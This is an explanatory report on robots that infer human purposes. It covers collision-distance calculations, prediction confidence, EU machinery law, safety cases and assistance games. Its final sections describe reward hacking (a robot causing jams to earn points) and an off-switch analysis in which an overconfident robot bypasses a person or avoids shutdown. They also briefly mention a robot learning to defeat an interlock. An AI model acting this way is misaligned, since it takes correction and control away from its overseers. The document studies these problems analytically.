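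A more informative trial would include tired or distracted people, count how often the robot came too close to stop in time, and estimate how hard it would have hit the person. *A Study on the Effects of Cognitive Overloading and Distractions* (2022), a paper on robots that help people get dressed, points out that earlier research generally assumes people either adapt correctly to the robot or behave consistently throughout the task. The worker at the packing machine might not do either if a colleague distracted her by calling her name.

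Adapting to people can also create problems. Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain that a worker may become anxious when a robot changes its path and approaches her, because she doesn't know where it will go next. They combined human-aware planning with a wearable device that signals the robot's planned path through touch. Lasota and Shah's participants felt safer with an adaptive robot, so anxiety isn't inevitable. But a robot that keeps changing its plans to suit the worker may be harder for her to avoid.

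### How far away does the robot have to be?

Safety standards for collaborative robots give a formula for the distance at which a robot must begin to stop as a person approaches. In simplified form it is

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r is the robot's. T_r is the time the robot takes to react, T_s is the time it then takes to stop, and B is how far it travels while stopping. C is an allowance for an outstretched hand and for errors in measuring positions.

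Suppose the worker walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves toward her at 1 m/s. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, then needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 m to stop. The allowance is 0.2 m.

| What the distance covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| The worker walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| The robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| The robot moves while braking | | 0.15 m |
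| Allowance for reach and measurement errors | | 0.20 m |
| Total | | 1.09 m |

More than half of the total is included because the worker might walk toward the robot. If the robot predicts that she won't, it can leave out that 0.64 m and work 0.45 m away from her. This would make it much more useful at a crowded machine. But if the prediction is wrong, the robot will be 0.64 m too close.

Suppose she turns and walks toward the robot when it is 0.45 m away. The robot takes the usual 0.1 seconds to detect this and react, and by then the gap is 0.19 m. If the robot brakes at a steady rate, they collide less than 0.08 seconds later, while it is still moving at about three-quarters of its original speed. This assumes the whole allowance was empty space. If her hand was already stretched out by 0.2 m, the robot would hit her hand before it started braking.

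In this example, the robot's sensors detected her turn, but the robot no longer had enough room to respond. Constant updates to the robot's predictions therefore do not justify the shorter distance. Engineers have to show that the prediction "she won't approach" is almost never wrong. If a robot relies on that prediction 500 times in a shift and it is right 99% of the time, we should expect five dangerous errors per shift.

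The robot could also work closer to her by slowing down. At 0.25 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking rate, it would stop in 0.075 seconds and need a distance of about 0.51 m. That distance is almost as close as the prediction allowed, and it remains safe if she turns around. But the robot would move at a quarter of its normal speed.

Predicting what a worker will do next could help without putting her at risk. A robot that expects her to approach could slow down early or take a different route, so that it rarely has to make an emergency stop. If the prediction was wrong, the robot would lose a little time. The danger comes only from using a prediction to remove a safety margin.

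*Developing safe and efficient robotic assistants for close-proximity human-robot collaboration*, Lasota's 2014 master's thesis at MIT, also treats safety and human-aware planning as separate jobs. Its safety system keeps a virtual model of the workspace up to date and uses it to calculate the actual distance between person and robot. The system responds quickly enough for people and robots to work very close together, and it can run on existing industrial robots without hardware changes. Lasota then separately tested how human-aware planning affects teamwork and satisfaction.

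### When the worker does something unexpected

Fisac and colleagues note that a robot that always assumed the worst would hardly be able to operate, because it would have to avoid all the many places a person could conceivably move to. They want a robot that leaves people more room when its predictions are poor and less when they are good.

They achieve this by using β to describe how well the robot's model explains a person's movements, rather than how reliably she chooses the best route. If she takes a detour around some spilled coffee that the robot doesn't know about, her route is perfectly sensible, but it will look irrational to the robot. The right response is to trust the model less. The robot therefore keeps a probability for each of about ten values of β and updates them with Bayes' rule whenever she moves:

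P(β | action) ∝ P(action | β) × P(β)

Suppose the robot knows only about bin A and considers just two values of β. If β = 1, the worker steps toward the bin 88% of the time and away from it 12%. If β = 0, the model can't predict her direction, so it gives each one a probability of 50%. The robot starts by treating the two values as equally likely.

| What the robot has seen | Probability that β = 1 | Predicted chance that her next step is toward A |
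|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 69% |
| Three steps toward A | 85% | 82% |
| Then one step away | 57% | 72% |
| Then a second step away | 24% | 59% |

A robot with β fixed at 1 would still predict a step toward the bin with 88% probability, even after she had walked away from it twice. The adaptive robot now barely favors one direction over another, so it has to leave room on both sides of her. It also gives less weight to older observations, so its predictions can become confident again when she becomes predictable.

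To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them with a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive version with two versions whose confidence in the model was fixed, one at a high level (β = 10) and one at a very low level (β = 0.05).

When people walked straight to a known destination, all three versions performed about equally well. When people had to avoid a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the adaptive version stayed farther from them and finished sooner than the other two. When people walked to a destination that wasn't on the drone's list, the adaptive version finished several seconds sooner but came about as close to them as the others did.

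The method therefore increased the distance in one of the three situations and did not noticeably reduce it in the others. Fisac and colleagues measured the closest approach in each run, which is a better indicator of danger than an average, but they describe even this as a "proxy" for safety. The simulation used recordings of people, so they couldn't react to the drone. The simulated drone flew at no more than 0.25 m/s, so we can't learn much from the results about a heavy robot arm that moves four times as fast. The team also flew a real drone around a person as a demonstration.

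Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that any guarantee depends on the model behind it, so their method ensures that collisions are very unlikely only if its assumptions hold. Lower confidence spreads out the predictions, but the robot still has to assume how fast the worker can move. The software estimates her walking speed from a running average of recent measurements. If she suddenly breaks into a run, the average will lag behind, and until it catches up the predictions may not reach far enough ahead, even when the robot's confidence in them is low.

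Each prediction also took so long that robots had to move slowly and could handle only one or two people. Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) reduced this delay in *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*. Their software represents a person's possible futures as many particles, each with a goal and a value of β, and each particle moves step by step as a person with that goal might. A graphics processor moves all the particles in parallel, and the places where many of them end up are the most likely. The software makes 125 predictions per second, and the researchers report that it runs 300 times as fast as an equivalent method on an ordinary processor. They also demonstrated a robot moving among several people with different destinations.

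If a system makes 125 predictions per second, a worker walking at 1.6 m/s moves only 1.3 cm between predictions. But the robot in the earlier example needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop, which is 50 times the interval between predictions, so predicting more often would hardly change the distance it needs.

The two projects also accept different levels of risk. Fisac and colleagues reject any point on the path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. In an example planner that Lu and colleagues describe, a point with a probability of 10% or more adds a penalty of 1,000 to the path, so the planner will usually avoid that point but isn't forbidden to use it. The designers chose both thresholds, and neither comes from data about injuries. A collision with a large industrial arm could be as likely as one with a tiny drone and do much more harm.

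### Recognising intentions from video

Both methods need a list of places where the person might want to go. A robot might instead watch her to work out what she is trying to do. In *IntentVLM*, Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026) test how well a model can do this from video. They define an intention as the goal that best explains someone's behaviour, and treat goals and intentions as the same thing, assuming the person isn't trying to deceive anyone or do something impossible.

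The system has two stages, both built on Qwen3-VL, a family of models that interpret video and text. The first model takes a video and a question about it and proposes several possible intentions. The second picks the most plausible one. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* takes a similar approach, proposing goals before checking them.

The main test uses IntentQA, a collection of videos with questions about why people do things. In one example, a man points at a screen to direct a child's attention. Each question has five possible answers, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. In this test, the second model chooses from these answers and doesn't need the first model's proposals. The table compares its accuracy on the test set with that of people and of "Blind GPT", a language model that answers without seeing the video.

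| Type of question | IntentVLM | People | Blind GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What intention explains an action | 84.10% | 77.76% | 52.16% |
| How someone carries out an intention | 88.60% | 80.22% | 61.28% |
| What came before or will come next | 83.95% | 79.05% | 43.43% |
| Overall | 85.15% | 78.49% | 51.55% |

IntentVLM did better than people on all three types of question. The overall figures make the difference look very slightly larger than it is, because IntentVLM's is an unweighted average across the types, while the figure for people gives more weight to the more common types. On a second set of videos, used for validation, IntentVLM's accuracy was 79.93% overall and 75.30% on questions about what came before or would come next, which are the most relevant to a robot working beside someone.

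Blind GPT's score shows that a model can get about half the questions right by choosing the answer that sounds most plausible, without watching anyone.

A robot at a packing machine would have to work out a worker's intentions without five answers to choose from. When Rahimi and colleagues removed the options, they scored the system's own answers by comparing them with the correct ones. On a measure of shared words, the two-stage system scored 19.18 out of 100, and a single Qwen3-VL model with no extra training scored 19.75. On a measure of similar meaning, the two-stage system scored 34.67 and the untrained model 41.04. A correct answer can score low on these measures if it is worded differently, so the scores don't show how often the system was wrong. But they give little reason to think it can identify an unfamiliar worker's intentions 85% of the time.

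Even 85% would be far too low for deciding how close a robot may come to someone. It might be enough for deciding which tool to fetch, because the worker can ignore the wrong one. A robot that correctly identifies her intention still lacks much of what it needs to avoid her. It has to know where her body could be within the next 0.4 seconds. Clearing the jam may take her a minute or so, and during that time she may step back, fetch a hook or turn to speak to someone.

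## What would show that a workplace robot may act on a purpose it has inferred?

If the employer wants the robot to clear jams and restart the packing machine by itself while people work nearby, somebody first has to show that this is safe enough. Law and technical standards set some of the conditions, but they do not define what would count as good evidence that a robot has understood a job.

### The rules in December 2026

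ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part on the robot and another on its installation in a workplace. According to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025), the 2025 revision took nearly eight years. It has more explicit requirements for functional safety, which is the reliability of the parts of a control system that protect people. It also incorporates ISO's previously separate guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, and adds cybersecurity requirements. The article's list of the main changes includes nothing about robots that learn.

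A two-legged robot adds another hazard, because it can fall over if it loses power. BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1 Robotics*, the proposal for a new standard, says that no ISO standard covers the hazards of self-balancing robots in factories. ISO 10218, for instance, doesn't deal with the risks of a robot that moves around. In mid-2026 ISO listed the resulting document, ISO 25785-1, as a committee draft, still several stages from publication. DIN's *Robotics*, a German project page, shows that European standards bodies plan to adopt it. A second part, on installing these robots, will come later.

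Companies can choose whether to follow a standard, but EU law binds anyone who sells machinery there. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It contains several requirements for machines that learn:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to cover hazards from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale.
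- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine has to tell operators, in a way they can understand, what it is going to do and why.

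The Regulation treats safety functions most strictly. These are functions, such as a protective stop, that serve a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, confirms that an independent body has to assess a safety function if it uses machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". For a system built into a machine, the assessment covers only that system. A manufacturer could therefore let a learned policy decide what the packing robot does and use a conventional controller to keep the arm away from people. The learned policy would then not need this assessment. But if the robot worked closer to the worker because it predicted that she wouldn't approach, the prediction would be part of a safety function.

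The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, takes it to include any system trained by machine learning, whether or not the system keeps learning after delivery. The Regulation's text also gives some support to a narrower reading, because it refers to "intended evolution" and to a "learning phase". The choice matters because a factory might freeze a trained network before using it, and only the broader reading would clearly cover that network.

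The European Commission is writing a non-binding guide to the Machinery Regulation that could help. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page tracking the guide's progress, reports that the Commission's expert group approved four chapters on 5 November 2026. The chapter on control systems covers cyberattacks and software logs. The editors had not yet fully approved the draft on AI-supported safety functions.

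The EU's AI Act would have imposed a second set of requirements on machinery, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removes machinery from the products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that must apply by 2 August 2028. Manufacturers will have to comply with the Regulation for up to 18 months before the added requirements apply. The Omnibus also delays the Act's high-risk requirements until 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

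The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks. The article also reports that no harmonised standards on AI exist under the Regulation yet. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard can presume that it complies with the law. Until there are such standards for AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act.

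It is also uncertain whether the part of a robot that infers purposes would count as a "safety component" under the amended AI Act. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus says that AI intended only for automation or user assistance has no safety function. But the definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people. A policy that can restart a packing machine is intended for automation, but someone could lose a hand if it fails, so the definition seems to include it.

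None of these EU texts requires a manufacturer to show that a robot has correctly inferred what a person wants. The published scope of ISO 25785-1 doesn't mention this either. The closest requirement limits the robot to a defined task, but if that task is "clear jams and restart the machine", a robot that restarts the machine at the wrong moment is still within its task.

### A controller that doesn't need to know the purpose

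Engineers can make a learned policy safer by putting a much simpler controller between it and the motors. Sharif (2026), in *Rethinking robotic safety*, recommends this design because learned systems don't always behave the same way twice. He wants the safety system to stay predictable even if the AI misperceives the scene. Sharif founded 3Laws, a robot-safety company, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but his reasoning doesn't depend on his company's products.

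The learned policy proposes a movement, and the safety controller uses its own sensors to check it against limits on speed, force and distance. If the movement would break a limit, the controller slows or stops the arm. In the earlier example, an arm moving at 1 m/s had to stay about 1.09 m from the worker, while an arm moving at 0.25 m/s could come within 0.51 m. If the policy proposes 1 m/s when the worker is 0.8 m away, the controller cuts the speed to 0.25 m/s, whether or not the policy has inferred the right purpose.

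This makes the evidence much easier to collect. The controller has few inputs and fixed logic, and engineers can estimate how often its components fail. An independent body can certify it without examining the neural network, and the certificate stays relevant after engineers retrain the network.

Sharif would also replace some expensive safety-rated parts with arrays of cheaper sensors of different kinds, and engineers would test each array as a whole. This works only if the sensors rarely fail together. Suppose each of two cameras misses a hand once in 1,000 times. Both will miss it once in a million times if their failures are independent, but about once in 10,000 if one miss in ten has a cause that affects both cameras, such as dust or glare.

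He goes further and argues for a "virtual, programmable cage", a software boundary that moves with the people and robots. European officials have not agreed on how far such measures may replace physical guards. According to draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), France objected to a draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on machinery risks. The draft would allow other solutions where guards are impractical, and France thought this conflicted with the Machinery Regulation. Some participants replied that guards shouldn't be the only acceptable solution.

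### A correct movement toward the wrong goal

In the earlier case, the worker reaches back into the packing machine for a scrap of cardboard after the robot has concluded that she has finished. The robot moves its gripper slowly to the start button, more than a metre from her, and presses it lightly. The movement stays within every limit on speed, force and distance, but the machine starts with her hand inside.

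The safety controller can't prevent this because it protects her from the robot's arm, and the danger comes from another machine. The robot could cause similar harm by switching off a fan that removes fumes, or by blocking an emergency exit with a box.

The Machinery Regulation's rules for restarting a machine are awkward to apply when a robot does the restarting. An operator at the controls must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning, and people must have time to get out or stop it from starting. A person at the start button can look into the machine, but if a robot presses the button, the employer has to rely on the robot's vision or on protection built into the packing machine.

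Relying on the robot's vision would make the vision system a safety function. If that system used machine learning, it could then need the independent assessment that the manufacturer had avoided by keeping the learned policy separate from the safety controller.

It is usually better to put the protection on the packing machine. A guard with an interlock, a switch that prevents the machine from starting while the guard is open, would keep the robot from starting it by mistake. The Regulation also requires machines to have a means of cutting off their energy supply, which people must be able to lock if reconnecting the supply could endanger someone. If the worker locks the supply off and keeps the key, the machine will not start even if the robot presses the start button.

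### Which hazards injure people?

Accident records could help engineers decide whether to worry more about moving arms or mistaken restarts, but European records are not yet good enough for this. The European Commission has paid for a study of accidents with high-risk machinery. By April 2026 the contractor had found inconsistent national data, a lack of detail and different reporting methods. The researchers had also tried to include accidents outside work, but the injury database was incompatible with their other data. The Commission planned to present the results at the expert group's next meeting, in October.

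Several participants wanted the study to find the root cause of each accident, and in particular whether the machine was at fault. For robots that infer purposes, the record would also have to include what the robot had inferred. If a robot restarts a packing machine with someone's hand inside, the packing machine has started when its button was pressed and the robot's arm has moved as designed, so checking both for faults would not explain the accident.

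The Regulation requires software-based safety systems in machines with self-evolving behaviour to be able to record data about their safety-related decisions, and it requires manufacturers to keep the data for a year. The data may be used only to show an authority, on request, that the machine complies. The requirement doesn't cover a learned policy outside the safety system, so an investigator might find out why the arm slowed down but not why the robot pressed the button.

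The Regulation requires Member States to report serious "close calls" as well as accidents. This is useful because a robot could press the start button at the wrong moment many times before anyone was hurt. But these events will appear in the data only if factories notice and report them.

### A safety case

Without a useful accident record, the employer needs another reason to trust the robot. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a robot that acts on an inferred purpose, it could consist of four claims:

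1. The robot has inferred the purpose correctly.
2. Its plan respects the job's precautions.
3. When the robot is in doubt, it goes into a safe state.
4. Later learning doesn't undo the evidence for the other claims.

The evidence is weakest on whether robots can infer a purpose correctly. Huang and colleagues' full system got the entire goal right in 47% of its kitchen tests, and it did not try to infer the reasons behind a goal. Watching people for longer wouldn't necessarily help, because the same behaviour can fit several purposes.

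A manufacturer can get round this by having the robot state the purpose and asking a person to approve it. The robot might report that it will switch off the machine, remove the carton, and restart the machine only when nobody is within reach. This fits the Regulation's requirement that a machine should communicate what it will do and why. But the safety case then depends on how well people check the statements. Engineers could measure this by planting mistakes in some statements and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers caught nine out of ten, they would still approve one wrong purpose in ten.

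Reviewers might judge a robot less accurately if it looks human. Prather and Keller (2025) warn in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* that a lifelike body encourages people to trust a robot too much and to expect it to understand far more than it does.

The stated purpose also has to control what the robot does. A robot could produce a sensible sentence about clearing jams while its policy follows some other cue. When Lee and colleagues altered the intent inside their policy, its success rate almost halved, which suggests that the policy was using the intent. A similar test at the packing machine would be to change the stated limits and check whether the robot's behaviour changes with them.

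Precautions are easier to check, because the robot doesn't have to discover all of them by watching. If a machine is likely to jam, the Machinery Regulation requires its instructions to include a safe procedure for clearing it. Engineers can compare the robot's plan with that procedure and would immediately see if the robot had left out switching off the machine. For machines with several start controls, the Regulation also requires devices that enforce the order of starting or stopping if safety depends on it. Such a device would prevent the robot from doing those steps in the wrong order even if its plan were wrong.

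But the instructions were written for people. They may not cover the risk of a gripper snagging on a conveyor belt, and they may omit a warning that a blade is still turning when the guard is opened, because a person is expected to notice. The robot's manufacturer has to look for precautions that a person would take without thinking.

The evidence is mixed on whether robots recognize when an inference is doubtful and respond with caution. Fisac and colleagues' drone software gave people clearly more room in only one of three tests, and the Munich kitchen system never asked for help when it mistook "release" for "reach". A robot that is confident in a wrong inference won't go into a safe state, so testers have to include situations that its designers didn't plan for.

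They also have to decide what the safe state is. A fixed arm can usually stop and hold still, though it mustn't drop a carton on somebody's foot. A self-balancing robot can't simply cut its power, because it would fall. Prather and Keller give an average weight of 66 kg for current humanoid robots and note that a falling one could trap whatever is underneath. The packing machine has a simpler safe state, which is to stay off until a person has checked it. Staying off loses some production time, but the machine doesn't have to infer what the worker wants.

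### How long would a test have to last?

Engineers could also try to show that the robot is safe by running it for long enough, instead of making the argument. Suppose they want to show that it has fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the upper limit for performance level d in ISO 13849-1. Engineers often require this level of reliability for a robot's safety functions.

If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is

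P(no failures) = exp(−λT)

For 95% confidence, a robot that is exactly at the limit should have only a 5% chance of getting through the test without a failure. This means that λT must equal ln 20, or about 3. With λ at one per million hours, T is about three million hours. If a failure does occur, the test has to be even longer:

| Dangerous failures in the test | Hours needed | One robot running day and night | 100 robots running day and night |
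|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 342 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 541 years | 5.4 years |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 718 years | 7.2 years |

A large fleet makes the test feasible, but the robots would have to run the same software and do similar work. The test hours would also have to include times when people reach into machines, because even three million hours in an empty warehouse would provide no evidence about mistaken restarts.

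Factory reports cover much shorter periods. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) repeats a claim by PIABOT Robotics that its G2 robot completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. Even if the claim is true, the same formula gives 95% confidence only that the robot makes fewer than one error every 2.7 hours. The trial may be good evidence that the robot can do the job, but it provides almost no evidence about rare accidents.

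### Why accuracy is a different measurement

The 85% accuracy of the Munich system, or of IntentVLM on its video questions, is a share of test items, so it can't be compared directly with a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours. To convert it into a failure rate, engineers would need to know how many inferences the robot makes in an hour and what proportion of the wrong ones would hurt somebody.

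Suppose there are six jams an hour and the robot makes one inference about each:

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 99% |
| Wrong inferences per million hours | 900,000 | 60,000 |
| Proportion of wrong inferences that hurt someone | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Injuries per million hours | 0.9 | 60 |

Robot A often confuses the two waste bins but still meets the target. Robot B rarely makes a mistake, but when it does, it tends to infer that the worker has finished while her hand is still in the machine, so it misses the target by a factor of 60.

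Test scores also don't reflect how serious each error is, and a score that counts video frames, like the Munich one, gives little weight to brief events. A safety engineer would want the errors listed by consequence, including how often the robot wrongly classified a person as out of the way.

### Testing the dangerous moment

Engineers can make the test much shorter by staging the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. They could put a dummy hand in the packing machine, vary the lighting, the sleeve and the position of the carton, and see whether the robot tries to restart it.

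Suppose that once every ten hours of normal work, the robot has to decide whether to restart the machine while someone's hand is in it. To stay below one injury per million hours, it must make the wrong decision less than once in 100,000 such situations. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 staged trials without a mistake. At two minutes each, the trials would take 10,000 hours, or a little over a year without a break.

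If we add a guard with an interlock that fails to block a restart once in 1,000 times, the robot can be wrong up to once in 100 times. Then 299 trials without a mistake are enough, which would take about ten hours. The learned part needs much less evidence because the interlock, which is simpler, provides most of the protection.

This calculation depends on three assumptions. The staged scenes have to resemble what happens in the factory. Somebody has to know how often people reach into the machine, and workers may be reluctant to admit to breaking the rules. The robot and the interlock also have to fail independently. If a worker in the recordings had taped down the guard switch to save time, the robot could learn to do the same, and both protections would fail together.

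The same numbers apply to tests of how a robot responds when it is unsure of a person's purpose. If it responds safely in all 299 staged cases, engineers can be 95% confident that it would do so in at least 99% of similar cases. But the robot needs its safe state most in cases that nobody thought to stage, and those may not resemble the tested ones.

### Are readable rules better evidence than a neural network?

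Readable rules let engineers check cases they haven't tested. Suppose a planner describes the packing machine with six yes-or-no facts, such as whether the power is on and whether the guard is open. A program can check all 64 possible combinations and confirm that the planner never lets the robot reach in with the power on. No number of successful trials would give the same certainty about a neural network, which receives a different camera image every time.

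As the table-cleaning study showed, rules also make errors easier to trace, but a logical rule can still fail if it depends on false information. For example, if the camera system misses a hand once in 1,000 times, the rule "Never restart while a hand is in the machine" will wrongly allow a restart that often. In the Munich tests, too, the vision system seemed to cause more errors than the rules. A modern neural network would probably detect the hand more reliably than the Munich colour tracker, though nobody can read how it does so.

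A sensible design uses a neural network to describe the scene and explicit rules to specify which actions are forbidden. Testers then need to check the logic of the rules and run staged trials of how well the network detects the few facts the rules depend on. For the restart rule, they can focus on whether the network detects hands and ignore whether it can tell mayonnaise from mustard.

This combination can't enforce a precaution that nobody has written down. A network trained on data from many factories might make the robot act cautiously around an unfamiliar hazard that no rule covers. That is a reason to keep this learned behavior as well as the rules, but an engineer can't claim from it that the robot will always be cautious.

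### Teaching the robot a new job on site

The evidence so far concerns a robot that has finished learning. But purposive learning is attractive partly because an employer could teach the robot another job next month, so the safety case also has to cover what happens when the robot learns a new job.

Under the Machinery Regulation, a physical or digital change to a machine is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. The change must also require either added guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects the new rules to require people who modify machinery to assess the risk.

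Teaching a robot a new job often won't count as a substantial modification, even though the job may be dangerous, because a manufacturer that sells a robot as teachable has presumably foreseen that customers will teach it. The manufacturer's original risk assessment is supposed to cover foreseeable changes in behaviour, but it can't include every machine that a customer might put next to the robot. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)202* (2021), which set out the reasons for the Regulation, questioned whether manufacturers could fully assess machine-learning applications before selling them.

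Whatever the law requires, the employer should reassess the robot when its new job changes who could get hurt or how:

| What the employer teaches | What could become dangerous | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing cartons of another size | The grip or the path of the arm | Force, reach and the risk of dropping a carton |
| Clearing jams at a machine with a second switch | Reaching in with part of the machine still on | The plan, against that machine's instructions |
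| Restarting a machine after clearing it | Starting with someone inside | The whole installation, including guards and interlocks |

Teaching a robot a new job can also change how it does its old ones. If the same network handles both, training it on the new job alters the numerical values that produce its behaviour on the old one, so the robot may get worse at something it had done safely for months. Test hours therefore count only for the version of the network that ran them. If a company updated the network every month, 100 robots would collect about 73,000 hours on each version, roughly 2% of the three million they need.

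Adding a readable rule can be less disruptive. For example, when a user taught the Munich system a rule for "pour," its other rules stayed the same. Engineers can get some of this benefit with neural networks by freezing some components and training only a new one. They still have to test how the components work together, because an unchanged component may receive different inputs.

The Regulation requires a machine to identify the software it needs to operate safely and to collect evidence of changes to its software. The machine must also log each version of safety software uploaded after sale and keep that record for five years after the upload. An engineer could use these records to find out which version was running when something went wrong, but not whether an update was safe.

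An employer could let the robot learn freely in simulation, test each new version on a fixed set of staged situations, including every close call from earlier versions, and install only the versions that pass. These tests would miss unfamiliar hazards. If engineers kept adjusting the network until it passed, the robot might do well only on those tests, so they would need to keep some situations out of that process. The interlock on the packing machine doesn't need retesting after an update, as long as the update can't alter its controls and the robot hasn't learned to defeat it.

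## Does learning people's purposes keep a robot aligned with what they want?

A robot can work safely and still do things nobody wants. At the packing machine, it might clear every jam without hurting anyone but throw away cartons the worker would have repacked. Alignment researchers took up goal inference because people find it very hard to write down everything they want, but their behaviour gives a lot of information about what they want.

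*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces the problem to a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener. If people can't easily interfere with a machine, he wrote, they should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The paper also cites a textbook example in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up. A packing robot that earned a point for every jam it cleared could likewise earn more points by causing jams.

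Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by estimating the reward from people's behavior, at least when engineers can rule out enough other explanations for that behavior. But a robot can infer a person's goal correctly and still behave badly.

### Serving a goal without adopting it

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, and his colleagues give the example of a robot that can learn, by watching someone in the morning, that she wants coffee. The robot shouldn't want coffee for itself. Similarly, a robot that served the packing worker's goals would try to finish in time for her to go home at five, whereas one that adopted her goals would try to go home itself.

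Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore give the robot one fixed objective, which is to maximise the person's reward. Learning changes only the robot's beliefs about what that reward is. They called this arrangement cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, and researchers now usually call it an *assistance game*. The person and the robot act in the same environment and try to maximise the same expected total:

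E[Σ γᵗ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)]

Here a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, γ sets how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one, and θ is what the person wants. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible value.

Because the person and the robot share the reward, she gains when the robot understands her better. This gives her a reason to teach and the robot a reason to ask questions. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the robot assumes she acts as if it weren't there.

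One of the paper's examples shows the difference. A person makes two items, which can be paperclips or staples. A robot watches her, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so she likes paperclips very slightly more:

| She makes | Value of her items | The robot then makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
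| Two paperclips | 1.04 | 90 paperclips | 46.8 | 47.84 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50 | 51.00 |

If a person were working alone, making two paperclips would be her best choice. But a robot learning from that choice would overestimate her preference for paperclips, so she does better by accepting a slightly worse result herself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that expert performance is not, in general, the best way to teach a robot, even one that expects expert performance.

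### Would the robot let people switch it off?

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve the goal once it's off. In Russell's words, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether making the robot uncertain about what people want would remove that reason.

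In the game, the robot moves first. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. If the robot is switched off, her payoff is zero.

Suppose the packing robot is about to throw away a dented carton. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the contents are broken, in which case throwing the carton away is worth +10 to the worker. There is a 20% chance that they are fine, and then it is worth −20. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is

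0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If it waits and she judges perfectly, she allows the good action and stops the bad one:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot doesn't need an instinct for obedience to prefer waiting. Her decision gives it information about the thing it is trying to maximise.

Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability e, whether or not the contents are broken. When she is wrong, she either stops a good action, which is worth zero, or allows a bad one. The value of waiting falls to

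(1 − e) × 8 + e × 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is less than 4 if e is above one third, so the robot would then prefer to act without her. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it will tolerate:

| Robot's confidence that the carton should go | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate above which the robot bypasses her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
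| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by bypassing a perfectly rational person. If the robot thinks an action could be either good or bad for her, it strictly prefers to wait for her decision. But if it is certain, it has no reason to wait for someone who might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a game in which the person communicates her preferences. When she is not fully rational, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

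Sometimes the robot should refuse to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. But the same calculation would let a robot ignore a competent worker if the robot were overconfident or underestimated her judgement. Earlier methods could make robots overconfident in many ways, such as by treating ordinary work as if it were meant to teach them.

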